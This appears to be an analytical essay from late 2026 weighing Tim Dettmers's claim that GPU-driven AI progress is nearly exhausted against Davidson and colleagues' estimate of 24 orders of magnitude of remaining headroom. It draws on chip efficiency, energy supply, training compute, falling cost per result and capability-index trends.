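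So GPUs have kept improving since 2018, but slowly. The price of computing fell by a factor of 1.5 a year between 1940 and 2001, according to Epoch AI figures in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters most to Dettmers's argument, grew by only about 13 percent a year. Dettmers is also right that the gains from using shorter numbers are limited. The B200 does four times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16, and going from 4 bits to 1 would at best bring another fourfold gain.

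The other half of his case is that "linear progress needs exponential resources". Machines and materials gathered in one place interfere with each other, and new ideas in a crowded field mostly refine old ones. His example is particle physics, where experiments cost billions of dollars and mainly rule theories out. The scaling laws for language models follow the same pattern. If reducible loss falls as the 1/6 power of compute, each halving of that loss takes 64 times as much compute as the last.

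Dettmers says that for years exponentially better GPUs canceled out this exponential requirement, so roughly linear spending bought linear progress. This is doubtful, because higher spending contributed more to the growth of training compute than better chips did. Epoch AI puts that growth at fivefold a year. Even if chips had kept improving at the twentieth-century rate of 1.5-fold a year, developers would have had to increase their spending more than threefold a year. With chips improving by 25 percent a year, they needed a fourfold increase.

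Neil Thompson and colleagues had given a similar warning in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They found that progress in areas such as image recognition and translation depended heavily on more computing power, and argued that continuing this way would soon become economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. They expected progress to continue if researchers found much more efficient methods. Developers have since found more efficient methods and have also spent far more.

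Dettmers is more pessimistic about methods. He thinks the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is already close to physically optimal, and that improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027. His conclusion about AGI also depends on his definition of it, which includes physical work. He expects robots to learn slowly because collecting data in the physical world is expensive.

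He still thinks AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, should write more than 90 percent of code and text. An AI model had produced over 95 percent of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation.

### Fu's reply about idle chips

Dan Fu answered Dettmers within a week. Fu runs the team at the cloud company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that GPUs execute. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he pointed out that training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and that the share is often below 10 percent when finished models answer users. He also argued that the models of late 2025 lagged behind what the newest hardware could do, because companies had trained them on older chips and had yet to show results from clusters of 100,000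 or more of the newest ones.

Fuller use can increase compute by at most a factor of five, which would lower reducible loss by about a quarter. Meta reached about 40 percent use with Llama 3.1, which would be twice Fu's figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classifies such work as optimization that takes a lot of effort and always has a limit. Fu's other suggestion, training with 4-bit numbers, would add to the gain, but Dettmers lists it among the gains that can be made only once.

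Another weakness of low utilization as evidence for Fu is that chips are often idle because they are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. When the two debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the movement of data between memory and processor, while Fu stressed the performance that better kernels and systems could recover. They can both be right, because software can cut the number of trips to memory, for example by serving many users per trip, but each trip still takes time and energy.

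### Where the 24 orders of magnitude come from

Davidson and colleagues wanted to know how far AI progress could go if AI systems began to improve their own software, design better chips and build more of them. They left out human obstacles such as regulation and described the result as a rough research note. Their total is a sum of separate estimates:

| Source of growth | Calculation | Orders of magnitude |
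|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match a human learner, then 4 to 12 more | about 13 |
| Chip technology | from 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule | about 6 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity × 3,000 times the energy | about 5 |
| Chip production with the Sun's whole output | a further 10^9 times the energy | about 9 |

The first three rows add up to 24 orders of magnitude, and all four to 33.

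More than half of the Earth-based total comes from software. The first 5 orders of magnitude come from comparing GPT-6's training with a human lifetime of learning. Training compute rose by a factor of about 10^4 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, from roughly 2 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues assumed an equal jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6, which gives about 10^29. A human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP on the middle estimate of the brain's computing. If GPT-6 and a person, once trained, got equally useful results from each operation, GPT-6 would have needed 10^5 times as much training. The lifetime figure could be a hundred times higher or lower, which shifts this part of the estimate by two orders of magnitude either way.

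The other 4 to 12 orders of magnitude would come from improving on the brain, an estimate based on a longer analysis that Davidson had not yet published. He and his colleagues give several reasons to expect such gains. By the standards of language models, the brain is undertrained. It has far more synapses than a lifetime of experience would justify, so a smaller network trained for longer could do as well with less computation. People also spend little of their time in focused study, and the brain evolved through blind search, under biological constraints that computers don't have.

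Someone who has studied for 10,000 hours by the age of 32 has spent 3.6 percent of their life studying. Even if the rest taught them nothing useful, which is surely too strong an assumption, the study argument would account for a saving of only a factor of 28, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. Most of the 4 to 12 orders must therefore come from better algorithms and better data. Neither gain can be calculated from physics, so the largest entry in the forecast is a judgment about software.

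**Chip technology.** The 6 orders of magnitude are the gap between current chips and Landauer's limit at 10 erased bits per operation. Davidson and colleagues allow only 2 of them for existing technology, based on Epoch AI's estimate of a 200-fold improvement for silicon. The other 4 would need devices that nobody has built. A conventional switch also needs about a hundred times Landauer's limit to be reliable, so getting all 6 would require a way to recover most of that energy.

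**Chip production.** This part uses energy as a proxy for the number of chips. They estimate that AI used between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025, and suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold. Some of that rise has already happened. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, and 35 gigawatts would be about 1 percent of the world's electricity.

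The factor of 3,000 for solar power is much more demanding. If it applies to the world's average electricity output of 3.5 × 10^12 watts, the target is about 10^16 watts. Solar panels that are 20 percent efficient average about 40 watts per square meter across day and night, so they would have to cover roughly half of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Covering 5 percent instead would lower the estimate by one order of magnitude.

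The 9 further orders of magnitude come from capturing all of the Sun's light, since the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of it. This would mean surrounding the Sun with collectors.

Delays between chips limit how much of the added compute a single training run can use. Gains in chips and production together add 11 orders of magnitude to total compute, but the latency wall at 2 × 10^31 FLOP is only 4.6 orders of magnitude above the training compute of Grok 4. Unless engineers cut these delays, most of the added hardware would have to train separate models, run experiments or run more copies of models.

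### How GPT-6 compares with the assumed 10^29 FLOP

GPT-6 almost certainly took much less training compute than the 10^29 FLOP that Davidson and colleagues assumed. In September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's ranking, the largest data center had the computing power of about 690,000 H100s. At 40 percent of its 8-bit peak, it could do 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, so a run of 10^29 FLOP in that time would have taken 23 such data centers. Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 1/200 of the assumed figure.

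If the estimate uses Grok 4's training compute instead of 10^29 FLOP, the gap between the model and a human lifetime shrinks from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and the midpoint for software falls from 13 to about 11. The midpoint falls to 10 for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is more than most of the Claude models of 2026 used.

The lower number does not mean a lower ceiling. If the models of 2026 are as capable as the GPT-6 that Davidson and colleagues imagined, developers have already made some of the available software progress. If they are less capable, a fair comparison would use the compute for a model that matches a person, but nobody knows that figure. In either case, the correction is smaller than the spread of 8 orders of magnitude in the estimate for improving on the brain.

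### The falling price of a given result

The clearest evidence on software is the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It counts all the tokens a model used, not just the price per token, and finds that the cost fell 13-fold a year.

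One of their examples is a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent, adjusted for guessing, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question, which Roodman and Bye calculate as a 725-fold drop in cost.

New chips cannot account for most of this. Forkast reports a test in which Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, served about 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt at an acceptable speed as the H200, an updated H100. Even if that whole gain had gone into lower prices, the remaining factor of 36 would have to come from smaller models, better training, better serving software and thinner profit margins.

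*The Price of Progress (2025)*, which Neil Thompson co-wrote, separates some of these causes. It estimates that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year overall. Thompson and his co-authors then compared only open models, whose prices should contain less monopoly profit, and divided out the falling price of hardware. They attributed the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. The 2020 warning was about progress "along current lines", and the later result shows how quickly algorithms have improved.

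Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given test score fell 75-fold a year just after models first reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up, although they did not test this. Developers may also train models specifically for the tests. One commenter on the article objects that useful work involves retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and that the price of those may fall much more slowly. Another points out that investors are covering the companies' losses.

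Even with generous allowances for all this, the fall in price counts against Dettmers's view that models and the software that runs them were nearly optimal in 2025. It doesn't by itself show that the best models will keep improving, since a company can make an existing ability cheaper without creating a new one. It also supports only a small part of the 13 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues expect from software, which would take 27 years at a threefold improvement a year. Their forecast involves AI systems that speed up the research, which would shorten that time if it happens on a large enough scale.

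### More chips and better-connected chips

On hardware, the evidence from 2026 is more favorable to Dettmers. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Much of this growth comes from buying more chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data centers' power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. The extra power accounts for a factor of three in that yearly growth, and more efficient hardware accounts for a factor of only about 1.3.

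Spending is growing just as fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic will spend nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, an annual bill of $40 billion would reach $10 trillion in four years, nearly a tenth of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculated in June that the five largest American builders of data centers were on course to invest more than their businesses brought in by the same quarter. Dettmers is right that exponential spending has to slow soon, but the limit in this case is money, and the slowdown could still come after his deadline of December 2027.

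His claim that GPUs no longer improve is weaker when memory and connections are counted. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's AI chips could do 4.6 times as much work running agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier, while their total 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The average chip could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work for the same amount of arithmetic.

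Agents depend heavily on moving data. A model working on a long task stores the intermediate results for all the earlier text in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. According to SemiAnalysis, a data center's software should send each conversation to a machine that already holds its cache, pass caches quickly between machines, and move those that don't fit to slower, cheaper memory. Faster memory, links among 72 chips in a rack, and better scheduling all help, even if the arithmetic circuits stay the same.

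Dettmers had expected some of these gains. He called the efficient movement of KV caches one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure, but thought the solution was fairly straightforward and that improvements to racks would soon run out. The growth Li measured is therefore compatible with Dettmers's forecast if it stops by the end of 2027.

In the meantime, demand for computing power may exceed supply. Epoch AI has argued that a shortage is likely, especially for agents that handle long texts, and that it would raise the price of the best models. People who can't afford those would move to smaller models, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. Ordinary users would therefore still see steady progress, even if a company trying to train a larger model experienced the shortage as a hardware limit.

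### What the models gained in a year

Dettmers wrote that models might stop improving meaningfully after Google's Gemini. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows no such plateau. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, first appeared in September 2024, and the index's top score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. Epoch AI gives a rate of 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

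A line at that rate from o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, reaches 154 in December 2025 and 167 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, seven points above the line, or about six months of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also describe the score as above the earlier trend. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index in the same month, so comparisons with older scores are not exact, but the scores would look very different if progress had plateaued.

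This acceleration is consistent with Fu's argument about lagging hardware, since developers had access to large clusters of Blackwell chips by 2026. But it is only weak evidence for the argument, because companies seldom say how they trained a model, and better methods could have produced the same rise. Models kept improving after July 2025 even though no publicly known training run was larger than Grok 4's. Developers either did larger runs without disclosing them or made better use of the compute they had.

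The index also complicates the claim that linear progress needs exponential resources. Its leading score has risen in a nearly straight line while compute has grown exponentially, which is the pattern Dettmers describes. But the index's points have no natural unit, and progress that is linear in points can be exponential in the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, found that this length doubled about every three months, a rate of about 16-fold a year. The rate hardly changed when the analysis excluded agents that were expensive compared with human labor. However, agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make this result look too favorable.

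None of this amounts to AGI as Dettmers defines it. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on the index, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for employees. The test covered only office work, and his definition also includes work in the physical world.

### Where the forecasts really part

The forecasts of one or two years and 24 orders of magnitude conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of limit. Dettmers is writing about the technological and economic limits of silicon GPUs that run transformers, at a price companies can pay in this decade. Davidson and colleagues ask what any device could do, with no deadline or budget. Even if GPUs stalled in 2027, some other device could still achieve the full 6 orders of magnitude of improvement attributed to chip technology.

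They do conflict over silicon itself, where Davidson and colleagues allow a 200-fold gain and Dettmers almost none. The 200-fold figure leaves out access to memory, which Dettmers considers decisive. If memory improves as slowly as its price history suggests, most of that gain will be of little use to a model whose parameters have to be fetched from memory. His objection is much weaker if engineers can put memory much closer to the arithmetic units, as the makers of the fastest systems of 2026 have begun to do.

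The larger disagreement is about software, where physics gives little support to either side. Dettmers thinks that the important ideas about moving and combining information have been found, so even a superintelligence would only fill in gaps. Davidson and colleagues treat the brain as proof that much more efficient learning is possible, and assume that a designer could improve on the brain by several more orders of magnitude. The record since 2025 favors Davidson and colleagues on the direction and speed of progress, but a trend of a few years can't show whether 3 or 13 orders of magnitude remain.

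Dettmers's forecast will be the first to be decisively tested, because it gives dates. When Epoch AI published its October figures, Nvidia had only recently begun to ship Rubin and had not yet reported any revenue from it. If agents cost at least as much to run on racks of Rubin chips as on racks of Blackwell chips, Dettmers will have been right about the hardware, regardless of what happens with software.
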